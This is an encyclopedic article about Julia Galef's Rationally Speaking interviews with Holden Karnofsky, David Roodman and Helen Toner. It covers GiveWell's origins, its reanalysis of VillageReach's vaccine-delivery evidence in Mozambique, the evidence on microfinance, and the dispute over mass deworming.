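# Julia Galef's Rationally Speaking interviews with Holden Karnofsky and other Open Philanthropy figures

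## The podcast, the organization and the four interviews

*Rationally Speaking* is a podcast about reasoning and evidence that the American writer Julia Galef hosted from 2010 to 2021, with the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci as co-host for the first five years. At least four episodes feature a guest who founded, advised or had worked for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of both organizations, appeared in 2011, the economist David Roodman in 2015 and 2017, and the AI policy specialist Helen Toner in 2019. The interviews cover how to choose a charity, whether small loans and deworming pills help poor people, and what outsiders get wrong about AI in China.

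### Rationally Speaking

Galef and Pigliucci started the programme together. New York City Skeptics, a local society for scientific scepticism, sponsored it, and Benny Pollak produced it in a Greenwich Village studio, according to Galef's short history on Rationally Speaking's *about the podcast* page. The complete episode list in Winamp's *Rationally Speaking Podcast* starts with "Why be rational?" on 21 January 2010. In those years the hosts often had no guest and debated a topic themselves, such as vegetarianism in one episode and the role of values in science in the next. Pigliucci last appeared as co-host in episode 132, which the two recorded before a live audience in April 2015. Galef then recorded and produced the show alone, and it became an interview programme.

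The podcast stopped in December 2021, after a conversation with Michael Faye of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. More than four years later, Play Podcasts' *Rationally Speaking Podcast* listed 263 episodes, with a median length of 51 minutes, and none newer than Faye's. In 2017 Galef estimated that a typical episode drew about 35,000 listeners, and a rare one around 100,000.

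Galef says on the podcast's home page that she likes to ask guests what they have changed their minds about and what they think are the strongest arguments against their own views. In *Julia Galef on making humanity more rational, what EA does wrong* (2017), an interview with Robert Wiblin for the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, she explained that, whatever the subject, she wanted to know what counts as good evidence in the guest's field and how much anyone could confidently know about the question. She was happiest when guests stopped repeating "cached" answers and began to think on the spot.

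Galef's background made her likely to ask about method. She studied statistics, worked for several years as a research assistant to social scientists, and left a doctorate in economics after one year, partly because she had seen how some papers were produced. One professor told her without embarrassment about running small surveys in advance to find the question wording most likely to produce the desired result. Her interviews with Karnofsky and Roodman are largely about what a study of a charity's work can establish and what a donor should do when the studies are poor.

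### From GiveWell to Open Philanthropy

Karnofsky described how GiveWell began in a talk at South Park Commons, a San Francisco technology community. In 2004 he was two years out of college, working at the hedge fund Bridgewater, and wanted to give money to whichever charity would do the most with it. He found no website that could help him get started. Around 2006 he and a friend, Elie Hassenfeld, set up a club of eight people who met every week to make their own estimates. The two then left their jobs to do this full time, with start-up money from former co-workers and their old boss.

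GiveWell began by making grants. Applicants had to provide information missing from their websites, and GiveWell published it along with its reasons for choosing the winners. When people asked why they should trust two unknowns from finance, Karnofsky answered that they didn't have to, because GiveWell explained its reasoning at length and readers could judge the arguments for themselves. He recalls that the money following GiveWell's recommendations took about four years to reach a million dollars a year. GiveWell was therefore still very small around the time of the 2011 interview with Galef and Pigliucci. It now directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

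The founders had expected poverty to be worse overseas, but the size of the gap surprised them. American programmes cost tens of thousands of dollars, while a five-dollar bed net protected two people for years. Nets were estimated to avert one infant death for every few thousand dollars spent. The evidence was also better abroad, since large effects are easier and cheaper to measure than small ones. For some years GiveWell worked only on global health and poverty.

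Open Philanthropy started from a different problem, which was how to give away a very large fortune. Karnofsky dates the meeting with Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz to 2012. The married couple had several billion dollars from Moskovitz's part in founding Facebook and meant to give it away within their lifetimes. GiveWell worked with them to launch a branch called GiveWell Labs, which would look into what Karnofsky calls "high risk, high reward" giving. The model was venture capital, where many investments fail and a few succeed well enough to make up for the losses.

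That is a long way from GiveWell's insistence on published evidence, and Karnofsky says he came to the history of philanthropy expecting its famous successes to disappoint. Two cases in particular changed his mind. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields in Mexico, including the work of Norman Borlaug, and so helped to bring about the Green Revolution, the great rise in harvests that Karnofsky credits with lifting more than a billion people out of starvation. Katharine McCormick and Margaret Sanger paid for obscure research on the reproductive cycles of rabbits in the hope of a contraceptive pill, and got one. No donor who waited for trial results could have backed either at the start. (The examples are winners that Karnofsky picked with hindsight, of course, and they give no idea how many similar bets came to nothing.)

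GiveWell Labs grew into Open Philanthropy, which became a separate organization in 2017, when Karnofsky left GiveWell to lead it. The name was in use before the separation, and Roodman appears in the 2015 episode notes as an adviser to the "Open Philanthropy Project". The organization recently changed its name to Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours recorded an interview with one of its advisers in October 2025 and had to add the new name to the transcript in brackets.

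### The four interviews

| Episode | Date | Guest | Post at the time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #38 | July 2011 | Holden Karnofsky | Founder of GiveWell | How to tell which charities do good |
| #136 | June 2015 | David Roodman | Senior adviser, Open Philanthropy Project | Microfinance as a cure for poverty |
| #180 | March 2017 | David Roodman | Economics and public policy expert (the episode notes name no employer) | The "Worm Wars" over deworming pills |
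| #231 | April 2019 | Helen Toner | Director of strategy, Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Misconceptions about China and AI |

The four interviews total a little over three hours. Only Roodman, in 2015, was listed in the episode notes as holding a position at Open Philanthropy at the time. Karnofsky spoke for GiveWell, the only organization that Rationally Speaking's *Evidence-based philanthropy (Holden Karnofsky)* (2011) connects him with, and by the dates he gives, he had not yet met Tuna and Moskovitz. Toner had already left Open Philanthropy for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Rationally Speaking's *Misconceptions about China and artificial intelligence (Helen Toner)* (2019) presents the episode as her observations from several years of talking with AI scientists and policymakers in the US and China. According to 80,000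 Hours, she later sat on the board of the OpenAI nonprofit and became the think tank's interim executive director. Nothing in the four interviews, then, is an official statement of Open Philanthropy's views.

Roodman's first visit was the fourth episode after Pigliucci left, so Karnofsky was the only one of the three guests whom both hosts interviewed. Before 2015 Roodman had been a fellow at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, and an adviser to the Gates Foundation. He had also written *Due Diligence*, a book on microfinance.

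Galef did at least four interviews with Open Philanthropy figures. Karnofsky's is the only one that fits among the first 120 episodes, but the notes give a guest's main job and leave out side work, so another guest may have advised Open Philanthropy without the notes mentioning it. Several other guests came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy are both close to the movement. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours appeared in 2014, the philosopher William MacAskill two weeks after Roodman's second visit, and Wiblin two months before Toner.

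Ajeya Cotra is not a guest on any episode in the feed. Cotra recalls in *AMA* that she joined Open Philanthropy in the summer of 2016. She worked there on AI and on how to choose between causes, and led its grantmaking for technical AI safety in 2024 before moving to METR, which evaluates AI systems. Her long podcast interviews on the subject were with 80,000 Hours. Karnofsky never returned to *Rationally Speaking* after 2011, and he and Cotra used other programmes and their own writing to make the case for putting AI first.

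### Galef's ties to Open Philanthropy

By the end of the decade Galef had ties to the people she was interviewing. According to EA Forum, she co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, in 2012 and was its president until 2016. Some of the later episodes opened with advertisements for GiveWell. She told Wiblin in 2017 that she had been running them for a few months, and that GiveWell credited her listeners with a disproportionate share of the donations from its podcast and other advertising. She called Toner a friend on air. Penguin Random House's undated biography, *Julia Galef*, describes her as advising OpenAI and working with the Open Philanthropy Project.

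In 2017 Galef was working part time for Open Philanthropy as a paid contractor, investigating why experts disagree. The project was her idea. When Wiblin took it for a grant, she corrected him, explained that contractors go through much lighter vetting, and joked that she "got in under the radar". On her website, Galef calls what seems to be the same work *The Update Project* and says that the contract covers her time and expenses.

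She began by looking for questions that bear on how to improve the world and on which thoughtful, well-informed people disagree. She then got to know experts on the various sides and brought them together over dinner with people from technology, finance, government and the media who had money or influence but no expertise in the subject. The aim was to find what she calls cruxes, which are beliefs that a person could not give up without changing a larger opinion. For example, someone might think eating animals is fine because animals cannot suffer. If evidence that animals do suffer would change that person's mind about eating them, the belief about suffering is a crux.

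The Center for Applied Rationality taught a stricter procedure, the "double crux", in which two people try to reach agreement by looking for a single belief that would change both their minds. Galef dropped the goal of agreement. In her experience, people did better when they tried only to understand where their views of the world differed, because someone intent on persuading tends to miss the other person's actual reasons. She suspected that this also changed more minds in the end.

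Wiblin doubted that most disagreements have cruxes, because people build their outlook from countless small experiences and no single one determines it. Galef largely agreed. She said that beliefs that would completely change both people's minds were rare, but that a typical dinner turned up three or four that would each make someone less confident. At the most recent dinner, the question was whether technology companies' hold on people's attention is a serious social problem. Galef doubted the data linking apps to depression and anxiety, but said that solid evidence would worry her a good deal. She and a guest also disagreed about what counts as harm. Galef was unwilling to say that an app hurts people who know its effects and still choose to use it as much as before. The guest thought that technology had shaped those people too deeply for their choice to settle whether it harmed them.

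AI was one of several subjects the project covered. The examples Galef gave Wiblin began with whether superintelligent AI is on the horizon and how likely it is to turn out well, followed by the San Francisco housing crisis and mass incarceration. The project was not AI research, and she was reluctant to call it research at all. She thought "outreach" or "community building" was more accurate. She described the project as "pretty much ideologically neutral" because she promoted no view on the questions themselves. Karnofsky, her client, had a slightly less neutral purpose. As she understood it, his main goal was to get influential people to engage seriously with effective altruism's habits of thought and with topics in or near the movement, including AI and animal welfare.

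These ties hardly affect how the first interview should be read, because Open Philanthropy did not exist in 2011 and Galef shared the questioning with a co-host. The 2015 interview also predates any contract on record. The objection probably applies most to Roodman's second interview, which dates from the same year as the contract and concerns deworming. GiveWell used to include deworming charities among its top recommendations. For the Toner episode, the relevant tie is the friendship.

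A contract and a friendship are reasons to check whether Galef went easy on a guest, but they are not evidence that she did. The contract was to stage disagreements, which makes soft questions less likely. If these ties had any effect, they more likely influenced whom she invited. Galef told Wiblin that her best opportunities had come through friends working on things they thought important, and she may well have found guests the same way. She did have critics on the podcast. In 2018 she debated the political scientist Rob Reich, who argues that philanthropy as it now works is bad for democracy, and in 2020 she and the economist Angus Deaton argued over whether effective altruism can help the poor.

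## Holden Karnofsky in 2011: how to choose a charity

Karnofsky came on the podcast in July 2011 to explain how a donor can tell whether a charity does any good. He argued that donors learn very little from the overhead ratio, the figure they most often look at, and that someone has to find out what the charity's work achieves. His best example was VillageReach, a small Seattle organization that delivered vaccines in Mozambique and was then GiveWell's top-rated charity. Within about a year, GiveWell had reexamined the evidence for VillageReach and was much less sure of it.

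### The overhead ratio

The overhead ratio is the share of a charity's spending that goes to administration and fundraising. By that standard, a charity that spends 90% of its money on programmes beats one that spends 70%. Karnofsky's first complaint was that charities can easily manipulate the number, since someone has to decide which costs count as programmes. If a fundraising mailing includes some health advice, the charity can record part of its cost as education. Honest accountants have to make such choices too. GiveWell (2012) found that $666,000 of the increase in VillageReach's Mozambique budget was headquarters costs allocated to the project.

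Karnofsky also thought that the pressure to keep overhead low leaves charities without enough money for things they need, such as evaluation and salaries that attract good staff. A charity that never measures its results looks thrifty but doesn't find out whether its programme works.

His most important objection was that judging charities by this ratio confuses efficiency with effectiveness. Suppose two charities receive $100,000 each. One spends 90% of it on a programme that averts a death for every $3,000, and so averts 30 deaths. The other spends only 70% on its programme, because it pays for better managers and a proper evaluation, but averts a death for every $1,400, and so averts 50. The 70% charity does more good whenever a dollar in its programme achieves at least 29% more than a dollar in the other's (90 divided by 70 is about 1.29). That is a small difference, given that some programmes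 have no effect at all. The ratio can still help identify a charity that spends very little on its programmes, but it is a poor way to choose between two that are honestly run.

Judged by overhead alone, VillageReach would have ranked below a charity that spent 90% of its budget on programmes. VillageReach spent about 75–85%, which GiveWell (2011) considered reasonable. When GiveWell first gave it the top rating, VillageReach (2009) wrote that it was "incredibly refreshing" to be asked about more than overhead.

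### Judgement in place of a formula

GiveWell had no better formula. Its staff read the evidence, questioned the charity and made a judgement. The hosts asked why anyone should trust admittedly subjective ratings, and Karnofsky pointed to GiveWell's published reasoning, as he did with its early doubters. This is a good but partial answer, because published reasoning only helps people catch mistakes that show up in it, and only if somebody reads it closely.

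Karnofsky thought donors should search as an investor does, for the few best options, without trying to grade everything. GiveWell had looked at about 400 international charities and recommended about 2% of them, or roughly eight. That figure doesn't show whether the famous charities were worse choices, because a charity could help people without winning a recommendation. Most of the charities GiveWell met collected little meaningful data and were reluctant to share what they had. Karnofsky's argument does establish that fame is no evidence of results, since a charity can become famous by being good at raising money.

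He regarded this as a broken incentive across the whole sector. A restaurant that serves bad food loses customers because they eat what they pay for. Donors, however, pay for help that strangers receive, often in another country, and rarely hear whether it worked. Charities therefore raise money by telling a good story, and one that reports its failures honestly may lose donations.

### The case for VillageReach

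In Cabo Delgado, a province in northern Mozambique, clinics had to fetch their own vaccines. Some closed during working hours while the staff made the trip. A district generally had one vehicle for all its health services, including ambulance trips. Vaccines often ran out, and keeping them cold on the road was difficult. From 2002 to 2007, VillageReach and a local partner replaced these trips with monthly deliveries. The delivery teams also recorded stock levels and repaired equipment, and VillageReach set up a company to supply the clinics with propane.

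According to VillageReach's 2008 evaluation, almost 80% of health centres had run out of at least one vaccine in 2004, and in 2006 the share was regularly under 1%. Between 2003 and 2008, the share of children who had received all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from 69% to 95%. In neighbouring Niassa, where VillageReach did not work, it rose from 55% to 70%. The evaluator, vaccination specialist Mark Kane, sat on VillageReach's board of advisers and had earlier led a programme that helped fund the charity.

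GiveWell used these percentages to estimate the cost of each extra immunization. For each year, it multiplied the gap between the two provinces by the number of children in Cabo Delgado who needed vaccinating. In 2003, the gap was 14 percentage points and there were 73,316 such children, which gives 10,264 extra immunizations. The total for the six years to 2008 was 95,610. VillageReach had spent $3,910,411, or about $41 per extra child immunized. *Disease Control Priorities*, a standard reference work on health spending, implied that $15 per immunized child corresponds to about $200 per death averted. At that rate, $41 per child corresponds to about $545 per death averted.

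Karnofsky's claim on the podcast that VillageReach saved lives for well under $1,000 each fits that figure. It repeats the wording of GiveWell's first review, in 2009, which arrived at about $460 per life by leaving out the cost of a second province.

The calculation depends heavily on the 14-point gap in 2003. GiveWell credited all of it to VillageReach because it believed the two provinces had started at roughly the same level. But VillageReach later told GiveWell (2012) that it had added districts in stages, and the project covered at most seven of the province's 17 districts until November 2004. If the gap existed before VillageReach arrived, and only the later widening counts, the same arithmetic gives about 34,000 children and roughly $1,500 per death averted.

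When the pilot ended, the provincial government took over and let the system return to collection. VillageReach restarted deliveries in June 2010 and hoped to reach eight provinces, but it was short of money. It therefore had room for more funding, meaning it could use additional donations for the work it did best. In April 2011 GiveWell estimated this room at about $1.03 million for the year and said it would stop recommending VillageReach once donations reached that amount.

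A donor who acted on the interview was paying for the expansion. GiveWell expected the expansion to cost about $400 per life saved counting only the spending in Mozambique, or about $800 including most of the organization's other costs.

### What the reanalysis changed

GiveWell's donors sent VillageReach more than $2 million, and GiveWell kept checking the results. In September 2011 it asked for the raw data behind the chart of vaccine shortages. The data matched the chart reasonably well, but clinics had no records for many of the months. Before February 2005 an average of 53% of health centres had been out of a vaccine, well below the "almost 80%" VillageReach gave as its 2004 starting point. In 2006, the year of near-zero shortages, many records were missing for nearly half the year, leaving about six months of solid evidence.

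Clinics without a record were usually ones the delivery team had not reached, so they were probably more likely to have run out of vaccines. VillageReach replied that the usual cause of a missed visit was an impassable road and that the vaccines often got through anyway. GiveWell also noticed that shortages did not jump after the months with missing data, and decided that this part of the evidence held up fairly well.

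The comparison with neighboring Niassa became less favorable to VillageReach after a national survey published in 2010 found a larger rise in vaccination coverage there than earlier figures had shown. Unlike VillageReach's evaluation, the survey used the same method in Niassa and Cabo Delgado. Coverage stayed flat in most other provinces, so a nationwide trend is unlikely to explain Cabo Delgado's success, but something other than VillageReach had clearly raised vaccination in Niassa.

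GiveWell's *Rethinking VillageReach's pilot project* (2012) considered two possible causes. Irish Aid and the World Bank had increased their support for immunization in Niassa, which would explain what happened there without diminishing VillageReach's achievement. Or both provinces may have spent more on vaccination from the "common funds" that foreign donors gave to the health ministry, in which case the government deserves some of the credit. GiveWell could not find out how the provinces had spent the money.

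In a log of its own mistakes, GiveWell (2012) named this problem the "government interest confounder": a charity arrives just as officials start to care about the same issue, and the charity gets the credit. GiveWell had no record of asking VillageReach why Niassa had improved. Readers could check GiveWell's reasoning, and at least one had looked into this question further than GiveWell had. Ian Turner, a donor, commented under the log that he had asked VillageReach the question in late 2009, before making a gift, and was told that Mozambique was still recovering from civil war and floods.

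If the pilot's deliveries were responsible, coverage should have fallen when they stopped. VillageReach's own surveys of one-year-olds found that 87.8% had received all their vaccinations in 2008 and 89.1% in 2010. But Cabo Delgado had also gained 20 health centres and a new combined vaccine after the pilot, and either could have hidden a decline. A national survey in 2011 did find a substantial fall in the province, while nearby provinces improved.

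GiveWell had been too quick to conclude that vaccination rates had fallen. Karnofsky wrote in December 2009 that they had dropped after the project, although GiveWell then had figures only for shortages. GiveWell's review at the time of the interview reported a sharp drop among infants, which turned out to be a misreading of the survey.

GiveWell then tried to find people who remembered what else was going on in Cabo Delgado. It published two conversations, with officials who had started their jobs in 2007 and 2010, too late to have seen much of the pilot in those roles. GiveWell's *Investigation of alternative hypotheses for vaccination coverage increases during VillageReach's pilot project* (2013) concluded that GiveWell had learned little from the effort. A month later GiveWell (2013) called the evidence that the pilot saved lives cheaply "suggestive but not conclusive". It was no longer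 confident in its 2009 cost estimate but published no new one, so the size of the original error is unknown.

The expansion went badly for more ordinary reasons. Government money for health workers' daily allowances did not arrive, so the workers stopped work, and neither of the first two provinces had any deliveries for several months in 2011. GiveWell reported in March 2012 that projected costs had roughly doubled and that VillageReach now planned to work in four provinces.

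GiveWell had removed VillageReach's top rating in November 2011, before the reanalysis, because the charity seemed to have enough money for the time being. After the reanalysis, GiveWell also preferred its newer top charities on the evidence, and said they would have been the better choice all along.

VillageReach had supplied most of the data that counted against it. In July 2012 GiveWell said it was seriously considering recommending more donations to VillageReach because the charity had been so open about its struggles, but it never made that recommendation. VillageReach gained little from GiveWell for its openness, which fits Karnofsky's earlier complaint on the podcast that charities gain nothing by admitting failure.

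### Schools, vaccines and Singer's pond

For contrast, Karnofsky discussed American education, where the evidence is weaker, and KIPP, a network of charter schools. Families have to apply to these schools, so good results may partly reflect which families apply. Even if the schools do raise test scores, it is unclear how much that will improve the pupils' lives. VillageReach only had to show that more children were getting vaccinated, because researchers already knew that childhood vaccines save lives.

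The hosts also asked how anyone can compare charities with different goals. GiveWell's reviews had no common scale at the time, and GiveWell left donors to decide, for example, how much schooling is worth a life. For VillageReach, GiveWell estimated the cost of averting a death, checked that this was low by the standards of global health, and did not try to value the other benefits. GiveWell's *Top Charities* (2011), published that November, included charities working on primary education in India, health care in rural Nepal and small loans in South Africa.

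Another challenge concerned the philosopher Peter Singer's best-known argument. Singer says that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. He argues that distance makes no moral difference, so people in rich countries ought to give up comparable sums to save children abroad. GiveWell's advice doesn't depend on this conclusion, because someone who regards giving as optional can still want the money to do as much good as possible.

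However, Singer's argument needs something like GiveWell's research. The passer-by at the pond can see that a rescue will save the child. A donor to VillageReach in 2011 had only an estimate of $545 per life saved, which GiveWell later disowned, and the vaccination rate might have risen anyway. This uncertainty need not cancel the duty to give, since a fair chance of saving a life may still be worth a lot of money. But it changes how much the duty requires, and Singer's pond example doesn't help us work that out.

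### GiveWell's method in 2025 and 2026

GiveWell now has a common scale based on moral weights, which are numbers for how much one good outcome is worth compared with another. To help set them, it commissioned the research organization IDinsight to ask people how they would compare saving a five-year-old's life with doubling one person's consumption for a year. According to IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, a substantial share chose to save the life no matter how many people would receive cash instead. GiveWell raised the value it placed on saving lives, partly because of the survey, and commissioned new studies in 2025.

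These weights have sometimes changed the results only modestly. The set GiveWell adopted in 2020 made three of its health charities look 4% to 13% more cost-effective relative to GiveDirectly, the cash-transfer charity. Karnofsky admitted in 2011 that GiveWell's ratings were subjective. The weights still are, but a reader can now change a number and see which charities' results change.

The evidence is better too. New Incentives, which pays caregivers in Nigeria to have their children vaccinated, became a top charity based on a randomized controlled trial, which assigns people or places to a programme by chance. Random assignment addresses the doubt about Niassa, because a government campaign would reach both the group in the programme and the group outside it. GiveWell doesn't assume that a trial result holds everywhere, though. It used to apply one estimate of New Incentives' effect to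 every Nigerian state, but replaced it with separate estimates as the programme spread. Trials found that vitamin A supplements cut young children's risk of death by 19% on average, but GiveWell expects a smaller effect in the places it funds today.

GiveWell now also routinely does the kind of checking it did on VillageReach. In "lookbacks", staff compare what they expected a grant to achieve with what they later think it achieved. One of the first two covered a $17 million grant to New Incentives. Staff have also looked for weaknesses in the case for their top charities. According to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, they found that they had not followed up worrying monitoring data well enough. GiveWell has since paid $900,000 for outside surveys of one charity's water programmes.

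The investor's search that Karnofsky described has changed the most. GiveWell (2012) called its approach from 2007 to 2011 "passive" because it found good organizations and supported them with unrestricted gifts. GiveWell says its vaccines team now starts with whatever is keeping children from being vaccinated and looks for a way to fix it. GiveWell also commits much more money now, with $418 million in grants in 2025 and more than $400 million in the first half of 2026 (GiveWell, 2026).

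GiveWell has recently estimated that saving a life costs about $3,500 to $5,500, six to ten times the figure for VillageReach's pilot. The programmes differ and prices have risen, but GiveWell's greater scepticism about evidence probably explains some of the increase. Careful evaluators still disagree. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, estimated that the same grants were 18% more cost-effective under its own model than under GiveWell's.

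## David Roodman in 2015 and 2017: microfinance and deworming

Roodman came on the podcast in June 2015 to talk about microfinance, which provides small loans and other financial services to poor people. He concluded that small loans do not reduce poverty on average, though he still saw a use for microfinance. He returned in March 2017 to talk about deworming, which means giving children cheap pills against intestinal parasites, often treating whole schools without testing anyone. He found the case for funding deworming reasonable, even though it depends largely on one experiment in Kenya.

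### Karnofsky's doubts about small loans

Karnofsky was already sceptical of microcredit, the lending part of microfinance, when he spoke to Galef and Pigliucci in 2011. Lenders charged interest of 30 to 100% a year, and 20 to 40% of borrowers left annually. At that rate, only a fifth to a half of new borrowers would remain after three years. Some may leave because they no longer need loans, but so many departures cast doubt on the claim that microcredit changes lives.

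Supporters pointed to high repayment rates, on the theory that anyone who pays back a loan with interest must have used it well. Karnofsky answered that repayment does not prove benefit. A family can repay by eating less or by borrowing from someone else. Roodman went further in GiveWell's *Conversation with David Roodman about microfinance*, an interview he gave while writing his book. He said a repayment rate can be too high, because a very high rate may mean the lender has enough power to collect in full from people in dire circumstances. He wanted to know how many borrowers drop out and why.

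The rate is also easy to inflate. GiveWell gave the example of a lender with $1,000 in loans that are all overdue and $2,000 in new loans that are not due yet. The lender can report that only a third of its lending is overdue, although nobody who was supposed to repay has done so. Fast growth therefore makes a lender look safer. Of 257 lenders GiveWell examined, 82 had expanded their lending by at least half in a year.

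Randomized trials are a better test of microfinance than repayment because they measure what happens to people's lives. But in 2011 Karnofsky had only two trials to rely on, and their results were mixed.

### Why credit is hard to test

According to the episode notes for Rationally Speaking's *Why microfinance won't cure global poverty* (2015), Galef and Roodman discussed why it is hard to design a good study of microfinance, even a randomized one. Borrowers choose to borrow, and as Roodman had told GiveWell, those who find a programme may have been about to succeed anyway. Lenders also choose where to work, so comparing places with and without a lender can be just as misleading as comparing borrowers with non-borrowers.

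A trial can deal with this by choosing at random where a lender opens, but the economist Jing Cai points out in VoxDev's *What have we learned about microfinance?* (2025) that this is only feasible where lenders are expanding to new places or new kinds of borrower. The results may not apply to long-standing customers, the usual subjects of lenders' success stories.

Researchers also cannot make anyone take a loan. Suppose a fifth of households in the chosen areas borrow, and each gains $100 a year. The average household there gains only $20, which a survey could easily miss. If people in the comparison areas find another lender, the measured difference shrinks further. A trial may therefore find no clear effect even when there is one, and the same problem comes up with deworming.

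### Three meanings of development

In the episode, Roodman and Galef went through the three conceptions of development by which he judged microfinance: escape from poverty, freedom, and the building of lasting institutions. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Learning from Microfinance's Woes* (2012) quotes the argument in his book that "the average impact of microcredit on poverty reduction of clients is zero". An average of zero is compatible with some borrowers doing well and others getting into trouble.

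The second conception comes from the economist Amartya Sen. Roodman explains that freedom, for Sen, means having more control over one's circumstances, not just freedom from interference. Very poor people have low and unpredictable incomes, so they arguably need financial services more than rich people do. A savings account can get a family through a bad month even if it never makes them less poor. Credit does less well by this standard because debt can also reduce a family's control.

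Roodman was more favourable about institutions. He compared Muhammad Yunus, the founder of Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, to Henry Ford. He thought Yunus had worked out how to provide microfinance on a large scale without losing money, though he hadn't really invented it. Lending to groups, for instance, shifts much of a banker's work onto the borrowers, who have to find out about one another. Roodman thought helping to build a self-sustaining institution was "arguably pretty good" by the standards of most aid.

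He therefore did not want donors to give up on microfinance. In Center for Global Development's *David Roodman*, a podcast about the book, he hoped that the industry would move from credit towards savings, insurance and new technology. He admitted to GiveWell that savings are harder to sell to donors, because a loan seems to go straight to a poor person, whereas a gift to a savings bank may pay for something prosaic. The loan's appeal is partly an illusion, since money given for loans can free up an organization's other funds. Roodman's best-known blog post, from October 2009, was about a related problem at the online lender Kiva. According to Financial Access Initiative's *Highlights of David Roodman's Microfinance Open Book Blog*, the debate it started changed how Kiva presents itself.

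Later research has mostly supported him. The economist Simon Quinn, who helped edit a 2025 review of the evidence, told VoxDev that standard microcredit "does not have transformational benefits on average". But experienced entrepreneurs often gain a good deal, and loans help households when cash is short. The reviewers also found benefits from more flexible repayment, such as letting farmers wait to repay until they can sell their harvest at a good price. Loans generally have not empowered women as hoped, although in one study in Pakistan they increased spending on girls' education.

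### The Kenyan school experiment

The deworming dispute began with an experiment by the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer in Busia, a county in western Kenya. They divided 75 primary schools into three groups. The first group got deworming pills from 1998, the second from 1999 and the third from 2001. All the treated schools received a drug against hookworm, roundworm and whipworm and, where needed, a second drug against schistosomiasis, which people catch from infested water.

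Miguel and Kremer reported that children in the treated schools attended more but did no better on tests. They also found that children who did not take the pills benefited, both in the treated schools and in schools nearby, because there were fewer worms to catch.

Spillovers make the result harder to calculate. Suppose the pills raise attendance by 8 percentage points in treated schools and by 3 points in untreated schools nearby. A simple comparison would show a gain of only 5 points. To calculate the full effect, researchers have to estimate how far the benefit spreads, and an error in that distance changes the total.

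About ten years later, Miguel, Kremer and two colleagues tracked down the former pupils. Those from the first two groups, who had received an average of 2.4 more years of deworming, earned 15% more outside farming and had 31% higher wages. This very large return on a few dollars' worth of pills is the main reason GiveWell recommended deworming charities.

### What the 2015 reanalysis disputed

The epidemiologists Alexander Aiken and Calum Davey reran the original study with its own data and code, then reanalysed the data using methods they preferred. Their deeply critical papers came out in the summer of 2015. The main disputes were over the spillovers and the gain in attendance, which became weaker under different assumptions, according to Everydrop's *Deworm the World*. All sides now agree that Miguel and Kremer overestimated how far the spillovers reached.

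The next day Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical research, updated its review of deworming trials and found little sign that mass treatment helps. The resulting argument became known as the "Worm Wars", though nobody opposed treating sick children. The Center for Global Development's *Mapping the Worm Wars* explains that the dispute was over whether treating every child, infected or not, is a cost-effective way to raise school attendance.

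Economists and epidemiologists read the same data differently partly because they have different rules for trusting a study. Epidemiologists want researchers to keep patients from knowing whether they are getting the real drug, and to register their analysis in advance. Miguel and Kremer did neither, so reviewers classed their study as being at "high risk of bias". Roodman wrote two posts on the subject before the episode. In the first, GiveWell's *Why I mostly believe in Worms* (2016), he accepted the label but complained that it doesn't show how large the bias might be. He cited research suggesting that two such flaws exaggerate results by about 10% and 22%. Correcting for both would reduce the 31% wage gain to about 23%, which is still very large.

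The economist Rachel Glennerster added in a comment that epidemiologists have good reason to be strict, because drug companies have millions of dollars at stake in a trial. She thought economists are more inclined to ask how probable an effect is and whether it is worth the cost. She also objected to leaving out studies of children known to be infected, arguing that if the pills help those children when a doctor treats them individually, they should also help when a school hands them out to everyone.

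Howard White of the Campbell Collaboration, which had published its own sceptical review, thought this kind of defence missed the point. The reviewers had combined the Kenyan study with many others, most of which found no benefit, rather than rejecting it. He did not see why GiveWell would base a worldwide recommendation on one of them.

### Roodman's check of the experiment

Roodman was not neutral, since he was a colleague of the people at GiveWell whose recommendation he was checking and had sat on the board of the organization that paid for the critical reanalysis. But he did look hard for problems.

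The most serious concern was that Miguel and Kremer had not assigned the schools to groups at random. They had listed the schools by area and then by enrolment, and counted off one, two, three down the list. In the worst case, this would have put the smallest school in every area into the first group. Roodman obtained the original spreadsheet and found that the areas had between 4 and 15 schools each, which mixed the sizes fairly well across the groups. The groups still differed at the start more often than chance would predict, but the treated children had generally been worse off, so the differences would tend to hide a benefit.

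A second experiment persuaded him further. In 2001 Miguel and Kremer randomly chose some of the treated schools and began charging families for the pills, about 40 cents for the basic drug. The number of children taking them fell by 80%. Years later, former pupils of those schools had wages about 14% lower than pupils whose pills had stayed free, or roughly 17.5% lower for each year of lost treatment. The first experiment had found a 13% gain for each added year. The estimate from the fee experiment is much less certain because that experiment was smaller and shorter, but its randomization was sound and the effect was in the same direction.

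The economist Owen Ozier also found that children who were too young for school during the original experiment later did better on reasoning tests if they came from the treated communities. This was true only of children born around the time of the treatment. If those communities had simply been better off, children born a few years earlier or later should have done better too. Roodman had not been able to check Ozier's data, but he concluded that the simplest explanation for all these results was that the pills had worked.

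### From Kenya to everywhere else

In his second post, GiveWell's *How thin the reed?* (2017), he considered whether the pills would work as well elsewhere and became less confident. Several dozen trials had found little or no short-term benefit from mass deworming. If the pills hardly affect children's health within a year or two, it is hard to see how they could raise earnings ten years later.

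Roodman answered that the reviews disagreed less than they seemed to. Cochrane estimated that mass treatment added 0.08 kg to a child's weight, with a margin of error that included zero, and reported no evidence of an effect. Kevin Croke and colleagues used more data and estimated 0.134 kg, with a margin that just excluded zero. These figures are compatible, and both suggest a gain of about 0.1 kg. In trials that treated only infected children, the gain was 0.75 kg. Mass programmes also treat many children who have no worms, which makes the average gain look tiny.

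One reader was not satisfied, because if only 15% of children are infected and the pills raise average earnings by 15%, the infected children would have to double their earnings. The figures for Busia are less extreme. There, 27% of children had moderate or heavy infections, but they would still have to earn about 55% more if they alone benefited. That is a lot to expect from a few pills. Roodman's argument about weight shows that a short-term benefit probably exists, but it doesn't explain how that becomes such a large long-term one.

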